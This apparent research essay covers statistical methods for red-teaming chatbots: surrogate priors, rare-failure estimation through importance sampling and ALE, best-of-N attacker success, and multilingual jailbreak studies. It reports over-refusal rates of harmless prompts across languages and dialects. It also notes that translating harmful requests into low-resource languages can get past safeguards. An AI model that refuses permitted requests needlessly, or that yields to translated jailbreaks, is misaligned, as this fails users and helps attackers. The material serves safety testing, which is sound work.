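ProEval gives no estimate when fewer than three earlier models resemble the one being tested. This is a sensible precaution, and few of the other methods have anything like it. But ProEval judges resemblance from other benchmarks, so a new model could resemble earlier ones on all of those and still fail in a new way on the prompts of interest.

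### When the features are weak

ProEval's main results also include a version that measures similarity with untuned embeddings, and they let us directly compare probes chosen by the acquisition rule with probes chosen at random. These are the errors for Gemini 2.5 Flash, in percentage points, with standard deviations where Huang and colleagues report them.

| Dataset | Random probes | Chosen probes |
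|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | 10.5 ± 7.3 | 17.8 |
| DIVE | 7.8 ± 5.1 | 11.7 |
| GQA | 9.1 ± 7.8 | 17.7 |
| GSM8K | 8.1 ± 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Jigsaw | 6.9 ± 5.8 | 4.8 |
| MMLU | 7.3 ± 5.3 | 8.0 |
| StrategyQA | 13.9 ± 8.7 | 12.8 |
| SVAMP | 11.0 ± 3.5 | 8.3 |
| ToxicChat | 8.2 ± 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Average | 9.2 | 10.6 |

The chosen probes did worse on five of the nine datasets. On average, both versions also did worse than random sampling without a surrogate, which had an error of 6.7 points.

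The results for chosen probes are reported without a spread, so we can't tell how much the error would change with a slightly different set of questions. On three of the five datasets where the chosen probes did worse, their error was within one standard deviation of the random probes' average, so chance could explain much of the difference.

The results for other models vary a lot. The table below shows the number of datasets on which chosen probes did worse than random probes with the same prior.

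| Tested model | Old scores | Untuned embeddings | Tuned embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| GPT-4o | 3 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 2 of 7 |

With embeddings, choosing the probes did worse than picking them at random in 23 of 50 cases. The gap could be large. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on SVAMP, a set of simple maths problems, the error with tuned embeddings was 3 points for random probes and 49 points for chosen ones. With old scores, choosing did worse in only 7 of 25 cases. An acquisition rule seems worth using only when the surrogate is likely to capture real similarities between prompts.

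### Planning for the worst prior

One proposed remedy is to choose probes that would still be informative if the prior were somewhat wrong. Huan and colleagues describe a version by Go and Isaac (2022), who consider every prior q within a certain distance of the experimenter's prior p. They choose the experiment whose expected information gain is highest under the least favourable of these priors:

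choose x to maximise the minimum of gain(x) over all q with D(q‖p) ≤ ε.

D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average of log(q/p) when q is the true distribution. It measures how far q is from p, and the experimenter chooses ε according to how much error to guard against.

The exact problem is too hard to solve, so Go and Isaac use an approximation that works well when ε is small. Huan and colleagues say how to set ε is still an open question.

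This approach would offer little protection in region B. The divergence from Beta(1,99) to a prior centred on the true rate, such as Beta(20,80), is about 28 bits. A small ε would exclude such a prior, and an ε large enough to include it would also include priors under which hardly any probe is informative. The method therefore suits a team whose prior is already roughly right, although a team needs the most help when its prior is badly wrong.

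### Looking for the model's errors

Catanach and Das propose two other criteria. Their *expected generalised information gain* averages the quantity

log [updated belief in θ / prior belief in θ]

over values of θ and data that come from the true model, while the beliefs come from the experimenter's model. Unlike ordinary expected information gain, it can be negative. In the weapons example, ten passes on the first prompt made the team surer about the second but lowered the probability density at its true rate of 80%. That is a loss of about 5 bits, although the team would have counted the smaller standard deviation as progress.

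Their other criterion, *expected discriminatory information*, measures how well an experiment could reveal that the model is wrong. It is the divergence between the results that a rival model predicts and the results that the current model predicts:

D(results under the rival model ‖ results under the current model).

Suppose the rival model puts region B's failure rate at 20%. One probe in B then has an expected discriminatory information of

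0.2 × log₂(0.20/0.01) + 0.8 × log₂(0.80/0.99) = 0.62 bits.

That is about a hundred times the expected information gain of 0.006 bits that the team calculated from its own prior. This proposal addresses the chatbot team's mistake more directly than the others do.

The team has to name a rival, which is difficult because it probably wouldn't have used such a confident prior if it had thought B's failure rate might be 20%. Catanach and Das suggest averaging over a set of plausible alternatives, or measuring how sensitive the results are to small changes in the model. A red team could use a standard rival, such as a failure rate twenty times the prior mean, for every region where it has no results of its own.

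They tested the criteria on two engineering problems. In the first, a mass on a spring was connected to a second mass that the experimenter didn't know about. Measuring only velocity gave the most information about the visible mass, but measuring a mixture of position and velocity was better for detecting the hidden one. The second problem used a model of an F-16 aircraft. The choice of sensor affected sensitivity to model error much more than it affected ordinary information gain, so giving up a little information could make the design considerably more robust.

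### Giving each verdict less weight

Barlas and colleagues change how the experimenter learns from data. In place of Bayes' rule, they use

updated belief ∝ prior × exp(−ω × loss),

where the loss measures how badly a parameter value fits the observation and ω, the learning rate, controls how much each observation counts. They use the same loss to choose experiments, so that results they suspect of being corrupted also have less influence on the design.

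The simplest loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observation. For pass-or-fail verdicts with a Beta prior, each probe then counts as ω of a probe, and r failures in n probes give

Beta(a + ωr, b + ω(n − r)).

This makes sense when verdicts are less informative than they appear. If testers write ten rewordings of each of ten prompts, and the chatbot responds the same way to every rewording of a prompt, the hundred verdicts provide only about as much evidence as ten. Setting ω to 0.1 would account for that.

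Setting ω below 1 gives new data less weight, so it is the wrong remedy for a bad prior. If the model fails two of ten probes in region B, the ordinary update raises the Beta(1,99) prior's mean from 1% to 2.7%. With ω = 0.2, the mean rises only to 1.4%. In a linear regression test with deliberately poor priors, Barlas and colleagues set ω to 1 because lower values could slow learning and worsen the results.

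They tested the method on four problems where the data had either outliers or a different kind of noise than the model assumed: linear regression, the timing of drug measurements, a person's preferences between baskets of goods, and the search for two objects. The method often beat standard Bayesian design when there were outliers. In the drug problem, where half the data could be outliers, it did better with corrupted data but worse when the model was right.

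Its most successful loss function can't be used for red teaming, because it depends on how the probability changes as the observation varies continuously, and a verdict is either pass or fail. The simple loss above can be used, but in the drug problem with corrupted data, the version using it got worse as more data came in.

Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, reach a similar update by treating design as a game. The experimenter chooses an experiment, and an opponent then changes the way the data arise, within a set distance of the experimenter's model, to make the experiment as uninformative as possible. Against the worst such opponent, the experimenter should raise the probability of each observation to a power α between 0 and 1, which has the same effect as ω above. When α is close to 1, the score for an experiment is approximately

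gain(x) − [(1 − α)/2] × variance of log(updated belief / prior belief),

with natural logarithms. The rule therefore favours experiments that give a steady amount of information over those that occasionally give a lot.

For the chatbot, this moves probes in the wrong direction. With α = 0.9, the penalty lowers the score of a first probe in D by about 6% and of a first probe in B by about 10%. B loses more because the rule penalises uncertainty about how much a probe will reveal. Most probes in B should pass and reveal almost nothing, but a rare failure would reveal a great deal.

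Abdulsamad and colleagues tested the method in a simulation that resembles estimating failure rates. An experimenter divides 100 subjects between two groups and estimates the success rate in each, starting from Beta priors. The experimenter assumes that subjects in a group are independent, but the results vary more than they would if that were true. The table shows the typical error in the estimated rates, in percentage points, and also includes the method from Barlas and colleagues.

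| Method | Subjects in the first group | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Bayesian design | 41 | 10.6 |
| Barlas and colleagues, α = 0.147 | 39 | 7.6 |
| Abdulsamad and colleagues, α = 0.147 | 0 | 7.1 |

The robust design with the lowest error put every subject in the second group and relied on the prior for the first group's success rate. This worked because the simulation drew the true rates from the experimenter's priors. A red team that sent no probes to region B and relied on its prior there would never find out if that prior was wrong. The Barlas design achieved most of the improvement while still testing both groups, which suggests that down-weighting the data mattered more here than changing the allocation.

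None of these tests involved a language model. Catanach and Das used mechanical systems, while Barlas and colleagues and Abdulsamad and colleagues ran simulations of other kinds. Huan and colleagues report no language-model test of Go and Isaac's method. For now, a red team has better reason to rely on simple checks than on a more elaborate acquisition rule.

### Checks a red team can run

The most useful check is to include some probes chosen without the surrogate. For the chatbot, the team could draw 20 prompts at random from each of the four regions and compare the results with the surrogate's predictions. Under the team's prior for B, the chance of seeing two or more failures in 20 is only 3%. At B's true failure rate, the chance is 93%, so the check would very likely expose the error. The 80 prompts would use 4% of a 2,000-probe budget.

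Sampling each region separately matters. If the team instead drew 200 prompts at random from ordinary use, it would expect about four failures based on its beliefs and see about six on average, a difference too small to cause alarm.

A team that monitors a system over time can make random checks a permanent part of its process. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where a reviewer can't examine every decision an AI system makes. The method always sends a decision to the reviewer when a confidence score is below a threshold, and otherwise sends it with a small fixed probability, γ. It weights each error the reviewer finds by the inverse of its probability of review, and uses the weighted errors to adjust the threshold.

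The share of errors that escape review provably stays within (1/η + 1/γ)/n of the target, where η is the size of each adjustment and n is the expected number of errors. This guarantee holds however poor the confidence scores are, but the bound is only tight when n is fairly large. With γ and η both at 0.1, it takes 400 expected errors to bring the bound down to five percentage points.

Random probes can also show whether the surrogate's predictions are *calibrated*. Among prompts with a predicted failure rate of about 10%, roughly one in ten should fail. The team should check this before updating the surrogate with the results, since a flexible model can match data it has already seen. The team should also check the margins of error, because in simulations by Abdulsamad and colleagues, the standard Bayesian intervals contained the true values much less often than they should have. Down-weighting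 the data improved the intervals' coverage.

Building a second surrogate is another test that needs few resources. The team could build one surrogate from old scores and another from embeddings, then probe the prompts where their predictions differ most. The second model doesn't have to be stronger. On the film reviews with wrong labels, the 7-billion-parameter surrogate worked well where the 70-billion-parameter one failed. Berrada and colleagues also found Gemma 3 4B particularly good as a surrogate for testing Llama models on a harder set of questions, which they attribute to it coming from a different model family. Agreement between surrogates is weaker evidence than disagreement, because two models trained on the same old results can miss the same new failure.

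The judge needs a separate check, because random probes scored by the same judge won't expose errors that the surrogate learned from it. Someone should read a random sample of the responses in each region, including those the judge passed, because rereading only the reported failures can uncover false alarms but not the failures the judge missed.

If the surrogate fails these checks, the team can still estimate the failure rate from the random probes alone. With 20 probes in each region of the chatbot, that estimate would be unbiased but have a standard error of 2.1 points, so the team would need a larger random sample before reporting it.

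## Whether rare failures can be measured within the budget

The invented chatbot fails on about 3% of requests, so even a small random sample turns up some failures. If its developers reduce that rate to 1 in 10,000, a team that sends 2,000 random probes has an 82% chance (0.9999²⁰⁰⁰) of seeing no failures.

Failures this rare can still matter. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a failure that occurs once in a million responses would happen about 2,500 times a day.

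### The rule of three

If the failure rate is p, the chance that n independent probes all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean run, set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and take logarithms:

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If n probes produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, by the *rule of three*. With 2,000 probes and no failures, the limit is 0.15%, or 1 in 667. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 probes with no failures.

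*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions a study that reported no misgrading in 2,800 runs of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a misgrading rate of up to 1 in 930. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, some models made no errors on a million maths questions, which gave an upper limit of 5.3 in a million on their error rate. This is higher than the 3 in a million that the rule of three gives because the paper used a stricter 99% interval.

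Measuring a rare failure rate takes even more probes than putting an upper bound on it. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, estimating it with a standard error of a tenth of the rate takes about a million probes.

The judge's false alarms also matter more when failures are this rare. If the judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless responses, about ten of every eleven reported failures will be false alarms.

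### What a surrogate learns from passes

Suppose the team thinks a region's failure rate is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. If the model passes all of the first 2,000 probes, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to 45%. The expected information gain from the first probe is about 0.00005 bits, compared with 0.08 bits when the two possible rates were 1% and 20%.

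Even after a model passes 2,000 probes with no failures, its estimated failure rate depends mostly on the prior. A Beta(1,1) prior gives a posterior mean of about 1 in 2,000, and Beta(0.1,0.9) about 1 in 20,000.

If every region starts with the same flat prior and every probe passes, adaptive allocation also has no differences in results to act on. A region's expected information gain then depends only on how many probes it has had, so a rule that gives equal weight to all the regional rates will probe the regions in turn.

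Allocation can help a great deal if rare failures are concentrated in a region that the team can identify. Suppose encoded text makes up 1% of use, and the model fails on 1% of it and never fails on anything else. The overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000, but the rate on encoded text is easy to measure. A team that knew this could probe only encoded text and would need about a hundredth as many probes as random sampling from all use. If the model also fails once in a million responses on the other 99% of use, the best allocation puts half the probes there and needs about one twenty-fifth as many as random sampling. If the model fails about once in 10,000 responses in every region, no allocation does much better than sampling in proportion to use.

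### More prompts or more tries

The team must also decide whether to send new prompts or repeat old ones. For a total of T responses with n tries per prompt, the variance of the estimated average failure rate is

(n × U + V) / T,

where U is the variance of the failure rates between prompts and V is the average variance of a verdict for a given prompt. Only the first term grows with n, so one try per prompt is best for estimating the average, as long as new prompts cost no more than repeats. If one prompt in 1,000 fails 10% of the time and the others never fail, U is 0.00001 and V is 0.00009. Ten tries per prompt would then nearly double the variance.

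Repeating prompts helps identify which ones can fail. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) ran 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark on two small models, first 5 times each and then 150 more times each.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, 5 tries | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Failure rate, 150 tries | 7.54% | 0.63% |
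| Prompts with a failure, 5 tries | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with a failure, 150 tries | 1,554 | 290 |

The extra tries hardly changed the average, but they revealed two to three times as many prompts that could fail. To see whether a team could find these prompts with fewer tries, Broadwater and Broadwater trained a classifier on the five-try results and used it to rank the prompts that had passed all five. The top tenth of the ranking contained 25.4% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 18.7% for Gemma, compared with the 10% expected from a random tenth. For Qwen, ranking prompts by their similarity to known failures did almost as well.

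Some of the hidden failures may be mistakes by the judge, which agreed with a human on only 80% of 200 responses. If the judge wrongly flagged one in 4,000 harmless responses, nearly 4% of prompts that never fail would still be flagged at least once in 150 tries. Broadwater and Broadwater found about the same share of hidden failures for Gemma.

### Predicting success after many tries

Repeats are also needed to estimate what a persistent attacker could achieve. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that success rates per try follow a Beta(α, β) distribution across harmful requests. If the attacker succeeds at least once on a share S of requests within n tries, the predicted share within N tries is

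1 − (1 − S) × (n/N)^α.

With α = 0.4, an attacker who succeeds on 50% of requests within 100 tries should succeed on about 80% within 1,000. In tests on 159 requests, using the Beta model to predict success within 1,000 tries from the first 100 gave an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Assuming that each request's observed success rate was exactly right gave an error of 12.0 points, largely because this treats requests with no successes so far as if they could never succeed. The Beta model errs in the opposite direction by implying that every request will eventually succeed.

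For a budget of about 8,000 attempts, Feng and colleagues suggest roughly 800 requests with 10 tries each, but they had too few requests to test this. They base the suggestion on an experiment with only about 800 attempts, where 80 requests with 10 tries each had an average error of 3.0 points, compared with 3.5 for 40 requests with 20 tries and 3.4 for 159 requests with 5. When they used about 8,000 attempts, the best split was all 159 requests with 50 tries each, with an error of 2.15 points, but 40 requests with 200 tries was almost as good at 2.27. A separate simulation with 10,000 attempts supports using about 5 to 10 tries per request when there are enough requests.

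### Importance sampling by hand

*Importance sampling* makes failures more common during the test and then corrects for having done so. It is the same idea as inverse-probability weighting, here applied to responses instead of prompts. The team samples from a less safe version of the model and multiplies each failure by

probability under the real model / probability under the less safe version.

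Suppose the chatbot can fail on a prompt in two ways, by giving dangerous instructions directly or by putting them in a story.

| Response | Real model | Less safe version | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instructions | 0.00006 | 0.30 | 0.0002 |
| Instructions in a story | 0.00004 | 0.10 | 0.0004 |

The true failure rate is 1 in 10,000. If 500 samples from the less safe version contain 145 direct answers and 55 stories, the estimate is

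(145 × 0.0002 + 55 × 0.0004) / 500 = 0.000102.

The standard error is about 6% of the true rate. Sampling the real model directly would take about 2.8 million responses to reach the same precision.

Now suppose the less safe version almost always gives direct answers and tells the story only once in 10,000 responses. The story's weight rises to 0.4. There is a 95% chance that none of the 500 samples contains a story, in which case the estimate will be about 0.00006, and its standard error will be small even though the estimate misses 40% of the true rate. If one story does turn up, it adds 0.4/500, or 0.0008, and the estimate is nearly nine times too high. The method is still unbiased, but with 500 samples it is useless in this case.

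In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) create the less safe version by *activation steering*. They compare the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then add the average difference to that activity as the model writes. To keep the weights moderate, they can mix in the real model's word probabilities or switch back to the real model partway through a response. The method requires access to the model's internals and word probabilities.

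On 313 harmful requests and five small open models, this method took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. It could estimate failure rates of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples. The reduction is far smaller than in the invented example, where the team had a less safe version of the model that was almost ideal. Angell and colleagues also found that ordinary rewording could change a request's failure rate by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to the rest of its region.

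### Learning which prompts fail

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* applies importance sampling to prompts. It uses maths problems with interchangeable names and numbers, each with about 100,000 versions. The method first draws versions at random. After each round, it becomes more likely to draw the names and numbers that appeared in failures. After ten rounds, it estimates the error rate, using weights to correct for the uneven sampling.

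This works when failures follow a pattern. In one problem, 82% of the errors by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer questions than uniform sampling, but most reductions were much smaller and some were close to zero. These counts also leave out a lot of computation, because the researchers took a majority vote over as many as 24 answers to each question and counted each vote as one inference.

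The method needs no access to the model's internals, so outside testers could use it on prompts built from a language, a topic and a style of request. But the first rounds still have to find some failures. With 1,000 prompts per round and a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, there is a 90% chance that all ten rounds find no failures, which would leave the method with nothing to learn from. Nobody appears to have tested it on red-team prompts.

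### Copying promising partial responses

Weighted ensemble sampling, the method that Liu, Didier and colleagues study, uses only the real model. It starts many responses to one prompt and pauses them at intervals. At each pause, it sorts the partial responses into groups, copies some from sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones. The copies share the original's weight, so ten copies of a response with weight 1/1,000 each get 1/10,000. The estimate is the total weight of the responses that end in failure, and it is unbiased however the method forms the groups.

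The grouping strongly affects precision. In the main test, a very small story-writing model produced toxic text about 1.2 times in 100,000. The best version, using 14,336 samples per run, was about as precise as direct sampling with twice as many. Grouping only by the toxicity of the text so far was worse than direct sampling, and random grouping was worse still. The best versions grouped responses by the model's internal activity, which outside testers usually can't see.

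Even the best version's estimates had a standard deviation of 2.0 in 100,000 between runs, which is more than the rate itself. The method's clearer advantage is that the team can reuse the samples if it later broadens the definition of a failure. A less safe version built for the old definition may rarely produce the newly included failures.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) try to estimate rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion by splitting a rare event into more likely steps. For example, nine steps with a one-in-ten chance each have a combined chance of one in a billion. Their method searches the internal activity of tiny models for states that make a chosen word the most likely output. The best estimator depended on how heavily they penalised underestimates, so a team should decide how much worse it is to miss a danger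 than to raise a false alarm.

### Reaching 1 in 100,000 with ALE

Reichherzer and colleagues use the difference between a model before and after safety training. At each word, their method, Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE), combines the two models' probabilities:

log p_α = log p_before + α × (log p_before − log p_after) + constant.

Setting α to −1 gives the trained model, and setting it to 0 gives the earlier one. Raising α above 0 exaggerates the earlier model's behaviour until failures become common.

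ALE first generates responses at several values of α, without judging them, to find a range where the logarithm of the failure rate seems to follow a straight line. It then judges about 1,000 responses at one value in that range. The word probabilities show how quickly each failing response becomes more likely as α rises, and their average gives the slope of the line. The estimate for the trained model is

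failure rate at α × e^(−slope × (α + 1)).

In the paper's main example, 124 of 1,024 responses failed at α = 4.5. If the slope were 1.7, the trained model's failure rate would be 12.1% × e^(−9.35), or about 1 in 100,000. Because the extrapolation is so long, a slope only 10% steeper would lower the estimate by a factor of 2.5.

The method's estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts for 37 of 41 failure rates, some as low as a few in 100,000. The tests used versions of one open model, Qwen3-8B, on short coding tasks with fixed prompts. The table gives the estimate divided by the direct count for each of the five rarest failures in the longer tasks. "Coverage" is the share of the real model's failures whose code also appeared among the amplified failures.

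| Failures per 100,000 | Coverage | ALE | Importance sampling, same responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 8 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 9 | 94% | 1.86 | 0.80 |
| 19 | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |

Importance sampling did well when coverage was high and failed badly when it was low, much as in the example with the missing stories. ALE was usually safer, but its third estimate was still about eight times too low. A team can't calculate coverage unless it already has a large sample of real failures, but it can compare the two estimates and treat a large gap as a warning.

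ALE also generated responses that it didn't label, for a total of about 3,600 per case on the shorter tasks. It needs full word probabilities from both models, which a developer has but a tester using a public chatbot doesn't.

### Forecasting from the worst prompts

Methods that sample responses to one prompt don't show how likely the worst of a million prompts is to produce a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate each test prompt's failure probability, p, and extrapolate from the ten highest values. They assume that −ln(p) for the worst prompt falls by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

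Suppose the worst prompt in 100 typically fails once in 10,000 tries, and the worst in 1,000 fails once in 1,000 tries. If p is the failure probability, this tenfold increase in prompts multiplies −ln(p) by 0.75, from 9.21 to 6.91. Two more tenfold increases with the same factor bring it to 3.89, so the worst prompt in 100,000 should fail about 2% of the time.

Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. They tested Claude models that are now old, and their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful text, which is easy to calculate with access to word probabilities. Without that access, the team has to run each prompt hundreds of times. The method also requires future prompts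 to come from the same distribution as the test prompts, so it can't be used to predict failures from a new style of attack.

### Where information gain could help

A rare-event estimate such as 1 in 50,000 shows how close the model is to failing on a prompt, which a pass does not. A team could fit a Gaussian process to the logarithms of such estimates and choose the next prompt by expected information gain. Each estimate may take 500 to 1,000 judged responses, so a budget of 20,000 responses would cover only 20 to 40 prompts, and choosing them well could matter a great deal. But importance sampling can miss a kind of failure and still give a small standard error, which would make the Gaussian process understate the uncertainty for similar prompts too.

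Using information gain could also reduce the number of tries needed for forecasting. Jones and colleagues suggest that a team could stop repeating prompts that are unlikely to be among the ten worst. The team could go further and give the next try to whichever prompt would most reduce uncertainty about the forecast.

Both combinations appear untested. In the closest experiment, Jones and colleagues used forecasts to choose which of two attacking models should get a fixed budget. The forecasts identified the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was better more often. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

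## Who bears the cost of a poor prior

Choosing probes badly wastes some of the red team's own money, but starting from a poor prior can also harm other people, because the prior helps determine which groups of users the red team never checks. In the chatbot example, these are the people in region B, who write in less common languages.

### How long region B waits

The team copied B's prior from ordinary requests, so it expects a 1% failure rate there and treats this guess as a hundred observations. The true rate is 20%. The rule that targets the aggregate rate scores each probe by w² × p(1−p)/(n+1)². Taking the square root keeps the ranking the same and makes the arithmetic easier:

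score = w√(p(1−p)) / (n + 1).

For B, this is 0.06 × 0.0995/101, or 0.000059. B gets its first probe once every other region's score has fallen to that level. The table shows how long that takes if the estimated rates stay at their prior means.

| Region | w√(p(1−p)) | Starting count n | Count when B's turn comes | Probes used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary requests | 0.0895 | 100 | 1,514 | 1,414 |
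| C: role-play | 0.0120 | 10 | 203 | 193 |
| D: encoded text | 0.0050 | 2 | 84 | 82 |

The team therefore runs 1,689 probes elsewhere before it tests B. Most of them go to A, which has the same prior as B but 15 times the usage weight.

A team with 1,600 probes would never test B. It would report an aggregate failure rate of about 2.06% when the true rate is 3.20%, an underestimate of more than a third. If the chatbot answers a million requests a day, 60,000 of them fall in B. The team would expect 600 of those to fail each day, but 12,000 would.

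With 2,000 probes, the team would have about a 91% chance of seeing at least one failure in B. After the first failure, the rule would send nearly all the remaining probes to B. Whether anyone notices the problem therefore depends largely on a difference of a few hundred probes.

Even when the team tests B, two failures in ten probes raise its estimate of B's failure rate only to 2.7%. With a prior that has the same mean but is worth 10 observations, the estimate would rise to 2.1/20, or 10.5%. The team would also first probe B sooner with this weaker prior, after 83 probes elsewhere.

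### Who gains and who is exposed

The red team chooses the prior, and the developer saves money when the team skips B. The developer doesn't have to pay for the probes or for finding people who can write natural prompts in those languages and check the responses.

Speakers of B are the most directly exposed to the failures the team misses, but other people may be exposed too. If someone uses Welsh to get the chatbot's help in planning a fraud, the victim could speak any language, and an attacker who learns about the weakness can translate a request into Welsh.

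A fourth group, which inherits the estimate, includes companies that build products on the chatbot, regulators who read the report, and the team that tests the next version. Suppose the first team runs 1,000 probes, of which about 836 go to A. Its belief about A then carries the weight of about 936 observations. If the next team uses this larger record as its prior for B, it will run about 13,000 more probes on A before its first on B. This delay grows as the developer collects more data on ordinary requests.

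### Failure rates across languages

Models are generally considered less safe in languages with little training data. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, cites a 2023 experiment in which translating harmful prompts into such languages succeeded against GPT-4 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for languages with plenty of data. More recent results vary widely between models.

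Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tested ten African languages in *AfriGuard*. They had a language model write scenarios set in particular countries, with two harmless and two harmful prompts for each. They machine-translated the prompts and had native speakers check the translations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol graded the responses from 0 to 100 for safety and language quality.

| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
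|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

These scores suggest that a prior copied from English would be nearly right for GPT-5.6 Luna and badly wrong for Llama 3.1 8B, although they aren't failure rates. Azime and colleagues also found that models often failed to help with harmful requests only because their answers were garbled or incomplete. A judge who looks only for harmful help would count such answers as passes, so a low failure rate in region B could mean the chatbot barely works there.

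AI agents are sometimes safer in less common languages. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) tried to get three models to carry out 176 harmful tasks in seven languages. An automated attacker had up to ten strategies per task, with up to ten turns each. The researchers measured the *hazard* in each language, which is the chance that the next strategy succeeds if all the earlier ones have failed, and divided it by the hazard in English. A ratio above 1 means the model is easier to break in that language than in English.

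The 95% interval for this ratio was 1.18 to 2.08 for Gemini 3 Flash in Urdu and 0.44 to 0.74 for Qwen3-Next in Telugu. GPT-5.1 showed no clear difference in any language. Five of the 18 comparisons with English showed a clear difference, and chance alone would produce about one. Qwen3-Next's result in Telugu may partly reflect clumsy use of tools, since some attempts called the right tools but didn't achieve the attacker's goal.

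Government institutes from several countries jointly tested two older open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of acceptable responses in other languages was generally within 10 to 15% of the English figure. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in the other languages. The automatic judge was also less reliable in some languages, disagreeing with human reviewers on 18.9% of responses in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. A team that did probe region B might therefore still get the wrong failure rate.

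In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) gave ten models the same 500 prompts in 12 South Asian languages. Only 12.8% of prompts received the same verdict in all 12 languages. But this is a strict test, because if each language independently matched the usual verdict 84% of the time, all 12 would agree on only about 12% of prompts. Some of the disagreement comes from the judge, GPT-4o, which agreed only moderately well with human reviewers.

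These studies show that a prior copied from English can be wrong in either direction. The chatbot calculation suggests that a team choosing probes by information gain would then neglect the affected language, but this is an inference, since none of the studies used an adaptive rule to decide which languages to test.

### When a group wrongly looks dangerous

Suppose the team instead gives B a Beta(20,80) prior because an old model failed 20% of the time on B, but the current chatbot fails only 1% of the time. If the results match the true rates, B gets about 83 of the first 1,000 probes, and its estimated failure rate is still 11%. The estimated aggregate failure rate is 2.7%, but the true rate is now 2.06%.

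A prior based on old results can be badly wrong. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) note that a 2023 study got harmful responses from GPT-3.5 to 83% of harmful prompts in Kiswahili. They tested seven newer models on 47 prompts from the same collection, chosen for the quality of their translations. Only DeepSeek's model exceeded 10% in any language, with 13.0% in Kiswahili and 17.4% in isiZulu.

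The newer models were much weaker in longer conversations. With machine-translated prompts, the average attack success rate in isiZulu was 49%. It rose to 62% when native speakers corrected the first prompt and adapted the rest of the conversation. Marx and Dunaiski conclude that poor translation had been hiding failures, which is plausible. But human testers also raised the English rate from 73% to 88%, where no translation was needed, so much of the increase may come from having a person adapt to each response.

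Extra testing could hurt B's users only indirectly, through what developers do with the results. Developers might respond to the inflated estimate by training the chatbot to be more cautious in B. If it then refused an extra 10% of harmless requests, B's users would face nearly 6,000 needless refusals a day, which a judge who counts only harmful answers would miss.

Needless refusals already vary widely by language. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that Olmo refused 6.5% of harmless prompts on safety grounds in Amharic and 47.9% in Czech, while Llama refused 25.0% in Amharic and 11.3% in Czech. Which of the two languages had more needless refusals therefore depended on the model. *TukaBench* (2026) reports that models often refused close to half of harmless prompts overall. Languages differed more clearly in how often the answers were irrelevant or incoherent, which happened more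 with prompts in African languages.

The dialect of English a user writes in can also affect refusals. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two small open models to complete sentences from Wikipedia about race, gender, religion and politics, and collected over 24,000 responses. The models refused more often when the user claimed to be Black, but refusals fell to nearly zero when the instruction was in African American Vernacular English or Singaporean English. Answers to instructions in these dialects also tended to be more negative about sensitive topics.

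Haq and Saldías wrote a single instruction for each dialect, all of them more casual than the standard version, so tone may explain part of the effect. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found a small difference in the other direction on a different task. Llama 3.1 8B refused 42% of prompts in African American Vernacular English and 39% in standard English. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 refused almost none in either.

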